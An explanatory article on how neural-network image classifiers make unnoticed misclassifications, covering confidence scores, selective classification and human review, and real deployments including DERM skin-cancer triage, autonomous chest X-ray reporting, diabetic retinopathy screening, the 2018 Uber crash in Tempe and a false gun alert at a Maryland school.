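# Neural network image classifiers in safety-critical use: unnoticed misclassifications and human review

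## What is an unnoticed classification error?

An image classifier is a model that assigns an image, or an object within it, to one of a set of classes, such as "benign" or "malignant" for a photograph of a mole, or "pedestrian" or "cyclist" for part of a road scene. Most classifiers in current use are neural networks, programs with millions of adjustable numbers (weights) that a training procedure tunes on labelled examples. They are used on medical scans, camera footage, road scenes and satellite images. A misclassification is an output class that differs from the true one. Better training makes misclassifications rarer, but Johnsen and Remonato (2024) point out in *SafetyCage* that it cannot eliminate them. Much therefore depends on whether someone notices them in time. A radiologist who spots a wrong label on the screen loses a few seconds, but the same label can have far more serious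 consequences if software has already closed the case.

### From pixels to a class

In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) trained a network that is small enough to follow from end to end. It sorts colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels into ten classes, including cat, dog and automobile. Every pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so an image enters the network as 3,072 numbers. Successive layers combine these numbers, and near the end the network has reduced them to 512, called features. Training adjusts the network's weights until the features help to tell the classes apart. Engineers don't choose the features, and a single feature need not correspond to anything that has a name.

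The last layer turns the features into ten raw scores, called logits, one per class. Each logit is a weighted sum of the 512 features plus a constant, and each class has its own weights. Larger networks work the same way. ViT-B/16, one of the networks studied in *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026), computes 768 features and 1,000 logits.

A logit can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function converts the logits into positive shares that add up to 1:

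pₖ = exp(zₖ) / [exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ)]

Here zₖ is the logit of class k, n is the number of classes, and exp(z) means 2.718… raised to the power z. Suppose a network has three classes, cat, dog and bird, and produces the logits 2, 5 and 1. The exponentials are 7.39, 148.41 and 2.72, and their sum is 158.52. Dividing each exponential by the sum gives 0.047 for cat, 0.936 for dog and 0.017 for bird. The network's answer is "dog", the class with the largest share. That share, about 0.94, is the maximum softmax probability, or MSP. The exponential turns differences between logits into ratios between shares, so dog's lead of 3 over cat becomes a ratio of about 20 to 1.

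### An answer for every image

The formula has no option for "none of these". The shares add up to 1 whatever the picture shows, and the network returns the class with the largest share. Softmax also responds only to the differences between logits. Subtracting 10 from each logit in the example gives −8, −5 and −9. These scores are all low, as they might be for a picture that resembles none of the classes, but the output is still "dog" at 0.94. The network assigns a class in the same way to a photograph too blurred for a person to make out. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) reports that when a network for handwritten digits was given random noise, the top class received 91% on average.

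A classifier has no correct answer available for an object outside its list of classes. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a dog crossing the road in front of a system whose classes do not include dogs. The classifier's confidence may still be high, especially when the object resembles a known class. *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns* (Chen, Xiao and Fang, 2026) reports that a stronger image encoder, the part of the network that produces the features, can make this worse.

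Object detectors, which draw a box around each object and classify it, have the same weakness. *Open-Set Object Detection By Aligning Known Class Representations* (2024) gives the example of a detector with a class for horses but none for zebras, which may label a zebra "horse" with high confidence.

Vision-language models, which learn from pictures and text together, still have this problem even though they have encountered almost every kind of object, because someone has to give them a list of classes. One family of these models converts the image and each class name into a string of numbers and picks the name whose numbers are closest to the image's. In *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models*, Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2024) ran six such classifiers on 50,000 photographs. They removed each photograph's true class from the list, so all six necessarily gave every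 photograph a wrong class. The models' own scores did little to distinguish these errors from correct answers. At a cut-off that kept 95% of the correct answers from a normal run, about half of the answers that passed were wrong.

Models that write free text, by contrast, can answer "I cannot tell", but they seldom do so unprompted. In *From Knowing to Abstaining*, He and Chen (2026) asked eleven models questions about photographs that could not settle them, often because the object was hidden or too small. Open models declined 11.4% of these questions and closed commercial models 16.3%. When asked outright whether each question was answerable, the open models recognised 78.0% of the unanswerable ones and the closed models 94.9%, but the closed models also rejected almost a third of the answerable ones. Similarly, *When VLMs Meet Image Classification* (2025) describes models that often failed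 to return "None" in labelling tasks when no candidate fitted, as with a picture labelled "porcupine" and a list made up of reel, radiator, sunglass, car mirror and tusks. The surrounding software can also force a choice. In one common set-up, described in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026), a program matches the model's free answer to the nearest class name, so even a refusal would be turned into a class unless the program checks for refusals first.

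A model can even describe an image that is missing. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, asked leading models of the time about pictures without attaching any, and the models confidently described a picture in over 60% of cases on average. The researchers warn, for example, that a model could diagnose melanoma when a skin photograph has failed to upload. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, retrained ten models to decline blank and mismatched images, which reduced the share of such images that drew an unsupported answer from 45–88% to 3–18%. However, in four training runs of one model, it also refused between 3.5% and 25% of good images.

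### What lets an error pass

An unnoticed error is a misclassification that a person or system acts on before anyone or anything has flagged it as doubtful. For example, a clinic might use a classifier to assess photographs of moles that patients send in. The classifier labels a melanoma "benign", and the software sends the patient a reassuring letter. At that moment nobody has the ground truth, which is the correct class established by other means. A biopsy would provide it, but no doctor orders one because the label is "benign". The software accepts the label automatically, so no one looks at the photograph. The harm appears months later, perhaps at another hospital, where the doctor who treats the tumour may never learn that a classifier processed a photograph of it. If any of these circumstances were different, the error would have a fair chance of being noticed.

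Later checks are of limited help. Ahmed and colleagues observe that the person who checks a radiology report or a field from an invoice, if anyone does, has usually not seen the original image. To that person, a fluent report on the wrong patient's scan looks like any other report.

*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) calls a failure "silent" when the answer is wrong but its confidence score is high enough for the system to accept it. This term is narrower than "unnoticed", because an error can also go unnoticed when the system computes no score or when a reviewer looks at the image and agrees with the wrong answer.

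Whether an error is noticed also depends on its type, and false negatives tend to go unnoticed more often than false positives. In tumour screening, a false positive is a healthy scan labelled suspicious, and a false negative is a scan labelled clear despite showing a tumour. (With many classes, every misclassification is a false negative for the true class and a false positive for the class that the network returned.) Suppose a network screens 1,000 scans, ten of which show a tumour, and labels 58 as suspicious, including eight with tumours and 50 from healthy patients. Doctors examine those 58 patients and soon discover all 50 false positives. The two false negatives are among the 942 scans labelled clear, which nobody has a reason to open again. A hospital that counted only the errors found in this follow-up would record 50 false positives and no false negatives. False positives can also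 go unnoticed, for example when a sorting machine throws a sound part into the scrap bin and no one checks it.

An object detector discards every box whose score is too low, so it may produce no output at all for an unfamiliar object, which is an extreme kind of false negative. In *FindMeIfYouCan*, Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025) examined a standard test of detectors on unfamiliar objects and found that one detector trained on driving scenes returned no box for 59% of the images in one collection. A mechanism that checks the detector's boxes for signs of error has nothing to check in those images. Montoya and colleagues also built a stricter test, in which most of the unfamiliar objects went undetected.

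### Confidence scores and human review

The basic remedy is to let the system accept some answers and send the other images to a person. The system gives each answer a confidence score, a number meant to be higher when the answer is more likely to be right, and compares it with a threshold. If the score reaches the threshold, the system accepts the answer and acts on it. Otherwise, it raises an error flag and sends the image to a reviewer. A flag on a correct answer is a false flag. Researchers call this selective classification. The idea is older than deep learning; *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) credits it to work by Chow in 1957.

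MSP is the standard confidence score, mainly because the network has already computed it. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) showed that correct answers tend to have a higher MSP than wrong ones. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) compared a wide range of scores and found that MSP performed best overall. Networks are often overconfident, so answers with an MSP of 0.94 may be correct less than 94% of the time. For sorting images, only the order of the scores matters.

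Ten imaginary images, ranked by confidence, show how to measure such a system. The network has classified two of them wrongly.

| Rank | Confidence | Answer | Decision at threshold 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | right | accept |
| 2 | 0.98 | right | accept |
| 3 | 0.96 | right | accept |
| 4 | 0.94 | wrong | accept |
| 5 | 0.91 | right | accept |
| 6 | 0.88 | right | accept |
| 7 | 0.83 | right | accept |
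| 8 | 0.74 | right | review |
| 9 | 0.61 | wrong | review |
| 10 | 0.52 | right | review |

Coverage is the share of images whose answers the system accepts without review, here seven out of ten. Selective risk is the error rate among the accepted answers, here one in seven, or about 14%. It would be 20% if the system accepted everything. The reviewer receives the other three images, one error and two false flags, while the system accepts the wrong answer at 0.94. A stricter threshold does not always lower selective risk. At 0.90 the system accepts five answers, one of them wrong, so selective risk is 20% again. It falls to zero only when the threshold is above 0.94, and a person then has to look at seven of the ten images. Whoever sets the threshold has to weigh the reviewer's time against the remaining errors.

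Traub and colleagues distinguish selective risk from generalized risk, the share of all images that are both wrong and accepted. In the example, generalized risk is one in ten. Selective risk matters to a patient whose scan the system has accepted, while generalized risk is closer to what a hospital needs to estimate how many silent errors to expect across all its scans.

Unlike these two numbers, AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not change with the threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The list has eight correct answers and two wrong ones, which makes 16 pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. Three correct answers rank above the error at 0.94 and seven rank above the error at 0.61, so 10 of the 16 pairs are in the right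 order and the AUROC is 0.625. If both errors had been at the bottom of the list, the AUROC would be 1, and the system could have accepted eight answers without a mistake. AUROC does not measure how often the classifier errs. A network that gets 1% of images wrong and one that gets 20% wrong can have the same AUROC, though the second lets far more errors through at the same coverage.

Real confidence scores perform better than those in this invented list. Gogulapati's network misclassified 708 of 10,000 test photographs, and MSP reached an AUROC of 0.923. Sending the 1,000 least confident images to a person would catch 425 of the errors, with 575 false flags, and leave 283 errors among the 9,000 accepted answers, a selective risk of 3.14%. At 80% coverage, 98 errors would remain (1.23%). At 50% coverage, a person would have to review 5,000 photographs, and eight errors would remain among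 the accepted answers.

These figures come from a single training run, and the test images were much like the training images, which is a favourable case. For ViT-B/16, Shin and Kim measured an AUROC of 0.88 for MSP on ordinary photographs. It averaged 0.85 across sets of images that were corrupted, unusually difficult, or drawn and painted, on which the network also makes more mistakes.

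## Which medical image classifiers act without a doctor's check?

Most medical image classifiers suggest an answer to a doctor, who then decides. A few can rule out further appointments and tests without a doctor looking at the image. Companies have built such software for suspicious moles, chest X-rays and eye damage caused by diabetes. Many patients checked for these problems turn out to be healthy and specialists are scarce, so software that correctly dismisses healthy patients saves specialists a lot of time, but it could also dismiss a patient who is ill without anyone noticing.

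### Skin lesions

DERM (Deep Ensemble for Recognition of Malignancy), made by the London company Skin Analytics, classifies photographs of moles and other skin lesions. English hospitals use it for patients whom a general practitioner has urgently referred with suspected skin cancer. According to *NHS South East rolls out skin cancer AI that discharges patients alone* (Stanciuc, 2026), 25 National Health Service (NHS) hospital trusts were already using it in October 2026. All 18 trusts in the South East were due to start from that autumn, which would extend it to another nine million people. The company says DERM has assessed more than 250,000 patients so far.

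A photographer or healthcare assistant takes a close-up of the lesion with a smartphone and a magnifying lens called a dermoscope. DERM gives the lesion one of seven labels: melanoma, squamous cell carcinoma, basal cell carcinoma, three types of abnormal or precancerous growth, or benign. NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology* explains that a "benign" label allows the hospital to discharge the patient from the urgent pathway. The patient receives the result and advice to keep watching the lesion. Cases with any other label go to an NHS dermatologist. Chelsea and Westminster Hospital (2025) announced that it was using DERM this way, with no review of benign results by its dermatology team.

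The classifiers described so far return the class with the largest softmax share, but DERM returns the most dangerous class whose score is above its threshold. *Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology* (Thomas, Hyde and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a lesion that is probably a harmless seborrhoeic keratosis but whose melanoma score is above the melanoma threshold. DERM labels it "melanoma". The company set the thresholds so that DERM would find at least 95% of melanomas and squamous cell carcinomas and 90% of basal cell carcinomas, which are common but rarely spread.

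This caution makes DERM's labels poor diagnoses. In *Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening*, Earnshaw, Cheung and colleagues (2026) followed the first 1,230 lesions that DERM assessed at a hospital trust in north-west England. Among 318 lesions that went straight from DERM to a dermatologist's clinic and then to biopsy, DERM had named the exact condition in 29% and the dermatologists in 62%. For triage, how many cancers DERM labels "benign" matters more than how often it names the exact condition.

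#### How many cancers DERM misses

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS on treatments and devices, examined this question before publishing guidance in May 2025. NICE's *Committee discussion* cites company data from hospitals already using DERM, where its sensitivity, the share of cancers it recognised, was 97% for skin cancer overall and 95% for melanoma. The company had collected data on 85,955 lesions between April 2020 and November 2023. Only 27,747 of them, about a third, had been assessed by a recent version of DERM and had a final outcome the company could use to calculate sensitivity.

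At 95% sensitivity, DERM misses 50 of every 1,000 melanomas. Some patients with missed melanomas would still see a dermatologist. Thomas and colleagues counted a melanoma as missed even when DERM had labelled it as another cancer, which also leads to a referral. If the data that NICE used follow the same rule, at most 50 of every 1,000 patients with melanoma would be sent home.

According to NICE, 6% of urgently referred patients prove to have skin cancer, or about 60 in every 1,000. At 97% sensitivity, DERM would miss about two of those 60.

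Because cancer is rare among these patients, another common measure, how often a program is right when it rules out cancer, looks better than it should. Stanciuc cites a 2024 report by the consultancy Edge Health, which found that DERM was right 99.8% of the time when it ruled out melanoma, against 98.9% for dermatologists who saw patients in person. A program that labelled every urgent referral "benign" would be right about 94% of the time on skin cancer, and more often on melanoma alone, but its sensitivity would be zero. *Over 230,000 patients assessed across the UK*, which reports Skin Analytics' own more recent monitoring, gives a sensitivity of 97% for 1,889 melanomas and 98% for 9,742 skin cancers of all kinds between December 2023 and November 2025. That means about 57 missed melanomas and 195 missed skin cancers among the lesions whose outcome the company knows.

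Dermatologists also miss some cancers, and NICE's committee looked at two studies that compared them with DERM. In one, DERM found 94.0% of cancers and dermatologists working from photographs found 97.0%. In the other, DERM found 96.0% and dermatologists who saw the patients found 93.8%. The margins of error overlapped in both studies, and the committee saw no evidence that DERM was less sensitive than the dermatologists. It also noted that neither study had tested whether DERM and the dermatologists were equivalent, and that one study had treated a single dermatologist's diagnosis as correct for every lesion that wasn't biopsied.

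The committee was also concerned that hardly any of the evidence came from people with black or brown skin. One of the two studies included no black participants, and in the other they made up 1%. Another concern was that DERM recognises only a few kinds of benign lesion, so a patient whose rash or growth is harmless but needs treatment may leave the urgent pathway without a diagnosis and join a slower queue. The committee also doubted that DERM would save dermatologists much time compared with a well-run service in which they assess photographs themselves.

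The committee's draft guidance recommended only further research. After a formal challenge, a review panel decided that the committee had not followed NICE's framework for early assessments. The final version, NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025), allows hospitals to use DERM for three years while the company gathers evidence. NICE will then review the decision. NICE's *Evidence generation plan for artificial intelligence (AI) technologies* (2025) requires data on DERM both with and without a human check, because results from one arrangement may not hold for the other.

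#### The second read

NHS England advises hospitals to consider starting with a "second read", in which a clinician checks the cases that DERM would discharge. Once staff are confident in the local set-up, the hospital can let DERM discharge patients without this check. For patients with black or brown skin, NHS England recommends keeping the second read throughout the three years.

Thomas and colleagues studied two hospital trusts, in Birmingham and West Suffolk, where a dermatologist working with Skin Analytics checked every planned discharge. An earlier version of DERM had marked 1,561 patients for discharge, and 12 skin cancers were found among the cases the dermatologist sent back to hospital. The dermatologist also checked 1,783 patients marked for discharge by a later version, and no cancers were found. Thomas and colleagues concluded that hospitals could safely drop the second read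 for low-risk lesions.

Anderson, Lo and Guitera (2024) disputed this in a commentary on the study. They pointed out that the share of patients with a recorded cancer fell by about half in Birmingham and almost 40% in West Suffolk between the two software versions, although nothing else had changed. They suspect that many patients were still waiting for a biopsy when the researchers counted the cancers.

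The later findings from north-west England support their caution. That trust also checked every planned discharge. Dermatologists reviewed 311 lesions that DERM had classified, discharged 231 and called in 80, of which 35 went to biopsy. Four of those proved to be cancers that DERM had labelled "benign" (one squamous cell carcinoma and three basal cell carcinomas). The true number could be higher, because nobody biopsied the 231 discharged lesions. DERM had labelled three other cancers, including an invasive melanoma, as "actinic keratosis", a precancerous condition. The trust sent these patients to a clinic anyway, but Earnshaw and colleagues warn that a hospital that gives such lesions low priority might take a long time to see them.

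The group that assessed the evidence for NICE estimated that a second read by a clinician could raise sensitivity from 95% to about 98%. If 60 of 1,000 referred patients had cancer, that would reduce missed cancers from three to about one. NHS England expects DERM to discharge around 30% of cases, so clinicians would check roughly 300 patients to find about two more cancers. Skin Analytics charges £17 for a second read, so this would cost about £5,100.

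Reversed discharges may create more work than the second reads themselves. Second readers in Birmingham and West Suffolk overturned between 36% and 49% of DERM's planned discharges, depending on the site and version. Each reversal gave a hospital dermatologist another case to review, and very few of these patients had cancer. A hospital that keeps the second read therefore loses much of the time it bought DERM to save.

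HealthDay's *EADV* (2026) describes a study of fully autonomous use involving 8,391 patients at two hospital sites, where 86% of patients agreed to let the software decide. After exclusions, the software discharged 31% of patients at one site and 25% at the other, saving an estimated 2,851 hours of clinicians' time compared with seeing everyone in person. False negatives were rare. The researchers found no harm during the available follow-up, but a patient with a slow-growing cancer may not return within that period.

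It is less clear that the saved hours shorten waiting times. *Real-world effectiveness of AI-assisted lesion triage on cancer waiting times* (2026) compared 24 NHS trusts before and after they introduced AI triage of skin lesions. The share of patients who waited more than 28 days for a diagnosis fell at some trusts and rose at others.

#### Lesions that the software does not assess

Some lesions go to a dermatologist because DERM is not suitable for them. Its conditions of use exclude patients under 18, open ulcers, lesions hidden by hair, tattoos or scars, and lesions on the palms, the soles, the genitals or under a nail. According to the company's data, about a quarter of the lesions on the urgent pathway fall outside these conditions. Staff apply most of these rules before DERM processes a photograph, so the safeguard depends on staff noticing, for example, a scar through the lesion.

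Poor photographs also lead to a human review. In north-west England, DERM could not analyse the images of 208 of the 1,230 lesions (17%), so a dermatologist assessed those lesions instead. HealthDay's *AAD* (2026) describes a company trial of a device called DERM+ in which 82 of 1,074 images (8%) failed the suitability check. Image checks and confidence scores catch different problems. An image check can stop an answer based on a blurred photograph, but a sharp photograph of a melanoma that looks harmless will pass.

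### Chest X-rays

One proposal is for software to report normal chest X-rays by itself and leave the rest to radiologists. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, explain that the United Kingdom prohibits this because its rules on medical radiation require a human to sign off every report. Those rules do not apply to DERM because it works from ordinary photographs. In the European Union, where medical devices need a CE mark to be sold, the company Oxipit obtained the first one for software that by itself reports chest X-rays with no abnormality. In the United States, Aidoc (2026) announced that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had given its First Read software a status meant to speed up access to promising devices. First Read only drafts the report, and a clinician still has to approve it.

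Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues (2026) reviewed 11 studies of software that separates normal from abnormal chest X-rays in *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*. They estimate an overall sensitivity of 97.8%, meaning the software misses 22 of every 1,000 abnormal images, and conclude that the technology is ready for clinical use. The results vary so much between studies that the average is of little help to a particular hospital. The table shows six of the studies, and its last column, calculated from the review's counts, gives the share of images labeled normal that were actually abnormal.

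| Patients | Abnormal images | Missed | Sensitivity | "Normal" answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital patients, Denmark | 1,100 | 10 | 99.1% | 7.7% |
| Hospital and GP patients, England | 500 | 3 | 99.4% | 0.8% |
| Hospital patients, Netherlands | 225 | 18 | 92.0% | 2.0% |
| Hospital patients, Singapore | 12,711 | 299 | 97.6% | 5.0% |
| Migrants at visa centres, United Arab Emirates | 19,632 | 749 | 96.2% | 0.08% |
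| General population, India | 3,033 | 1,011 | 66.7% | 0.1% |

The Danish and Indian results show why a hospital needs both of the last two columns. The software in Denmark missed fewer than 1% of the abnormal images, yet one in 13 of its "normal" answers was wrong, because most of the patients had an abnormal X-ray. The software in India missed a third of the abnormal images, but only about three in 1,000 people there had one, so just one "normal" answer in 1,000 was wrong. Anyone who saw only the share of "normal" answers that were wrong would think the Indian system far better than the Danish one.

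High sensitivity also limits how much work the software saves. The Danish system recognised only 28% of the normal images as normal, and radiologists still had to read the other 72%. It cleared 130 of all 1,529 images (8.5%). Nash and colleagues cite studies in which software tuned for autonomous use found more than 99% of abnormal images but cleared only 28% to 67% of normal ones.

The best result in the review comes from a Russian study of 575,549 preventive X-rays, whose first author is also named Vasilev. According to the review's counts, the software missed 290 of 260,348 abnormal images and raised no false alarms on 315,201 normal ones. These counts are hard to accept because they imply that 45% of people at a preventive check had an abnormal X-ray, while the review gives the usual range as 1% to 20%. For the review, Vasilev and colleagues reconstructed most of the counts from published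 percentages, which may explain the discrepancy. The Russian study is also the only large one in the review conducted under real working conditions.

The main argument for removing the radiologist is the shortage of radiologists. Nash and colleagues report that the United Kingdom has 30% fewer than it needs and that an estimated 330,000 X-rays have waited more than 30 days for a report. Software can process images within minutes at any hour and doesn't tire. Radiologists also make mistakes, partly because they spend most of their time on normal images. A delayed report can harm a patient as much as a wrong one, so a fair comparison would weigh the software's misses against the cancers that grow while X-rays wait for a report. The sensitivities in the table don't measure the harm from these delays.

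A normal X-ray does not always mean a healthy patient, which is one argument against letting software clear X-rays without a doctor's check. Nash and colleagues describe a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss, who may need a CT scan even if the X-ray is clear. A radiologist who reads the referral can recommend the scan, but software that analyses only the image cannot. There is also no agreed definition of "normal". Mild signs of ageing may count as normal in one study and abnormal in another, which changes both the miss rate and the number of images the software can clear.

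Removing the normal images would change the radiologists' work as well. They would see a higher proportion of difficult cases, which could tire them, and trainees would have fewer chances to learn what a normal chest looks like. Radiologists who rarely see a normal image may also become less sure when to call one normal. A hospital could reduce some of these effects by giving trainees a set of normal images to study, or by sending radiologists a random sample of the images the software cleared, which would also reveal some of its errors.

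Responsibility for autonomous reports is harder to settle. The instructions for current radiology software usually make the clinician who uses it responsible for the decision, but in autonomous reporting no clinician makes the decision. Some people would hold the manufacturer liable, and others the hospital. Patients appear wary of autonomous AI. In a survey that Nash and colleagues cite, 80% of respondents supported using AI in radiology, but only 5% supported autonomous AI.

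### Diabetic eye disease

Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels of the retina. This is called diabetic retinopathy, and it can cause blindness if untreated. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, to screen for the disease in ordinary doctors' offices. It was the first device the FDA authorised to make a screening decision without a clinician interpreting the image. The FDA later authorised EyeArt and AEYE-DS for similar use.

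Office staff photograph the patient's retinas, and the software first checks whether the images are good enough. If they aren't, the staff try again, using drops to widen the pupils if necessary. If the images are still unusable, the patient needs to see an eye specialist. For usable images, the software either reports more than mild retinopathy and refers the patient to a specialist, or reports a negative result and advises another screening in 12 months. The software doesn't look for other eye diseases such as glaucoma, so a negative result doesn't mean that the eyes are healthy.

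Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices*, tested the device on 900 people with diabetes. The device detected 87.2% of those with more than mild retinopathy, so it would miss about 128 of every 1,000 people with the condition. That is more than twice the rate at which DERM misses melanomas, but retinopathy usually develops slowly, and a patient who returns a year later gets another chance of detection. A patient whom DERM discharges is advised to watch the lesion but has no follow-up appointment.

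The trial obtained usable images from 96% of participants, but a smaller share of images was usable when clinics in Thailand tried Google's software. In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*, Beede and colleagues (2020) observed nurses using the software in 11 clinics. Previously, the nurses had sent their photographs to an eye specialist and could wait weeks for an answer. The software was meant to answer within minutes, but it rejected 21% of the 1,838 images it received in the first six months.

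Many clinics had no room that could be properly darkened, and some images came out dim or blurred. The software applied a strict quality standard, partly to avoid wrong answers, and rejected some images that the nurses thought showed the retina well enough. Under the study's rules, a patient with a rejected image had to see a specialist at another site. For some, that meant a long journey and a day without pay, although the software had found no sign of disease. Some nurses expected needless referrals, so they discouraged patients from taking part.

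A refusal like this flags a problem with the image before the software gives an answer that could be wrong. It protects patients only if a person is available to take over without placing too great a burden on them. Google's researchers later changed the procedure in Thailand so that eye specialists reviewed the rejected images with the patients' medical records, and patients had to travel only if the specialist thought it necessary.

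## What have misclassifications cost outside medicine?

A misclassification on a road or in a police operation can cause harm within seconds or minutes, whereas the harm from labelling a melanoma "benign" may take months to appear. In these faster settings, investigators can sometimes recover exactly what the software output and when. Such records exist for a fatal crash in Arizona, a false gun alert at a school in Maryland and the arrest of a woman in Tennessee. Researchers have also tested whether AI models would mark a school in satellite photographs as a military target. The test harmed nobody, but armed forces already use AI to help select targets.

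### The Uber test car in Tempe

At about 10 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an experimental self-driving car struck and killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a lit road where there was no crosswalk. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own driving software, and an Uber operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, obtained the car's data, and its *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes what the software did in the six seconds before the crash.

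The software could label an object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", meaning unknown. It predicted the object's path from its earlier positions and from a goal that depended on the label. For example, it normally gave a vehicle in a traffic lane the goal of driving along that lane. It gave an "other" object no goal and treated it as stationary. It also set no goal for pedestrians away from a crosswalk, but it could predict that they would cross the road if it kept detecting them and labelling them as pedestrians.

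Whenever an object's label changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions. A single position gives no speed or direction, so the software had to start its prediction again. The table shows how often this happened with the woman in Tempe.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
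| 3.9 | vehicle | along the lane next to the car's |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | switches several times between vehicle and other | switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane |

The first of these labels came from radar and the others from lidar, which measures distances with laser light. The same problem can arise when software labels objects in camera footage.

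The software tracked the woman until the crash but never labelled her a pedestrian. "Bicycle" was a plausible label for a person pushing one, but it led the software to assume that she would ride along the lane with the traffic. Although she was walking into the car's path, until 1.5 seconds before impact the software always predicted that she would either stand still or move along the next lane, out of the car's way.

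The software predicted a collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to delay emergency braking for one second because the company feared that false alarms would make the car brake hard unnecessarily. The operator received no alert when the delay began. When it ended, the car could no longer avoid the woman within Uber's braking limits, and Uber had not designed the software to brake hard just to lessen the force of a collision. With 0.2 seconds left, the software sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown, but the car hit her at 39 mph.

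#### The changing label as an error flag

The changing labels showed that something was wrong, even without the ground truth. A road user does not turn from a vehicle into a bicycle within a second, so if software gives both labels to the same object, at least one is wrong. A program can detect this by comparing each new label with the previous ones. The label "other" was an even clearer sign of doubt, since it meant that the software had not recognised the object. Yet Uber had designed the software to predict that an object labelled "other" would stay where it was.

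These signs came early enough to be useful. By 4.2 seconds before impact, the software had switched from "vehicle" to "other" and back. By 2.6 seconds, it had switched several more times, most recently to "bicycle". The car was then travelling at 44.6 mph, or about 20 metres per second, and was about 50 metres from the point of impact. Uber limited braking to 7 metres per second squared, and the braking could increase by no more than 5 metres per second squared each second. Within those limits, the car needed 1.4 seconds and about 26 metres to reach full braking, and another 16 metres to stop. On this rough calculation, which ignores software and brake delays, it could have stopped about eight metres short of the woman without an emergency manoeuvre.

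A car should not brake hard every time a label changes. Labels probably also change for many distant or half-hidden objects that pose no danger, and sudden braking has its own risks. Of 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's test cars in autonomous mode, 25 were rear-end collisions in which another vehicle hit the test car. A changing label could instead prompt the car to slow down gently and alert the operator. A false alarm would then do little harm, and the car would need less distance to stop if the danger were real. It is unsafe to assume that an unchanging label is correct, because a network can give an object the same wrong label throughout.

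After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes. The software can then detect that an object is crossing the road without identifying it. Uber also allowed the car to brake as hard as its limits permit when a collision is unavoidable.

#### The operator and the Volvo system

Uber relied on the operator to catch what the software missed. She had put her phone at the bottom of the centre console, and the NTSB counted 23 glances in that direction during the last three minutes. The final glance began six seconds before impact, just before the software first detected the pedestrian. It ended about one second before impact, when the car was already too close to stop.

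The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash and concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the woman or hit her with less force. It listed Uber's inadequate safety culture as a contributing factor, including its failure to guard against the complacency that tends to develop when people supervise automation that usually works. The operator had driven the same stretch about 23 minutes earlier and looked down there for 26.5 seconds without incident.

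The Volvo also had its own system for detecting pedestrians and braking, but it switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Both companies considered the two systems incompatible, partly because their radars used the same frequencies. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulated sensors worked perfectly, so the real system might have done worse. Even so, a second system with its own way of recognising pedestrians could have caught an error that Uber's software did not flag.

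### The gun alert at Kenwood High School

Armed police came to a school in Baltimore County, Maryland, even though people had noticed within two minutes that a gun alert was false. The county's schools use software from Omnilert that searches camera footage for guns. When it detects a possible gun, it sends the image to trained safety staff. According to The Baltimore Banner, the staff notify the police if they validate the alert and take no action if they cancel it.

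On the evening of 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was outside Kenwood High School after football practice with an empty crisp bag in his pocket. Baltimore County Public Schools' *Staff and community update* (2025), a joint statement with the county police and a councilman, gives the sequence of events. The software raised an alert at 7:04 p.m. By 7:06 two school safety officials and a member of the police department had reviewed and cancelled it. At 7:17 the principal reported the alert to the officer assigned to the school, who called the local police precinct because it was after school hours. The first patrol officer arrived at 7:23.

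Allen told The Baltimore Banner that police pointed guns at him, handcuffed him and searched him. They found the crisp bag. In WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*, he recalls about eight police cars. Public Justice (2025), a legal advocacy organisation, says officers also held other students at gunpoint.

The safety staff followed procedure and rejected the image. Principals and other administrators also receive Omnilert's alerts and cancellations, but only for awareness, and they are not supposed to act on them. The principal nevertheless made a report, which led to a second series of messages to the police that bypassed the staff who had reviewed the image. Patrol officers received a report of a suspicious person with a weapon, even though the alert had been cancelled.

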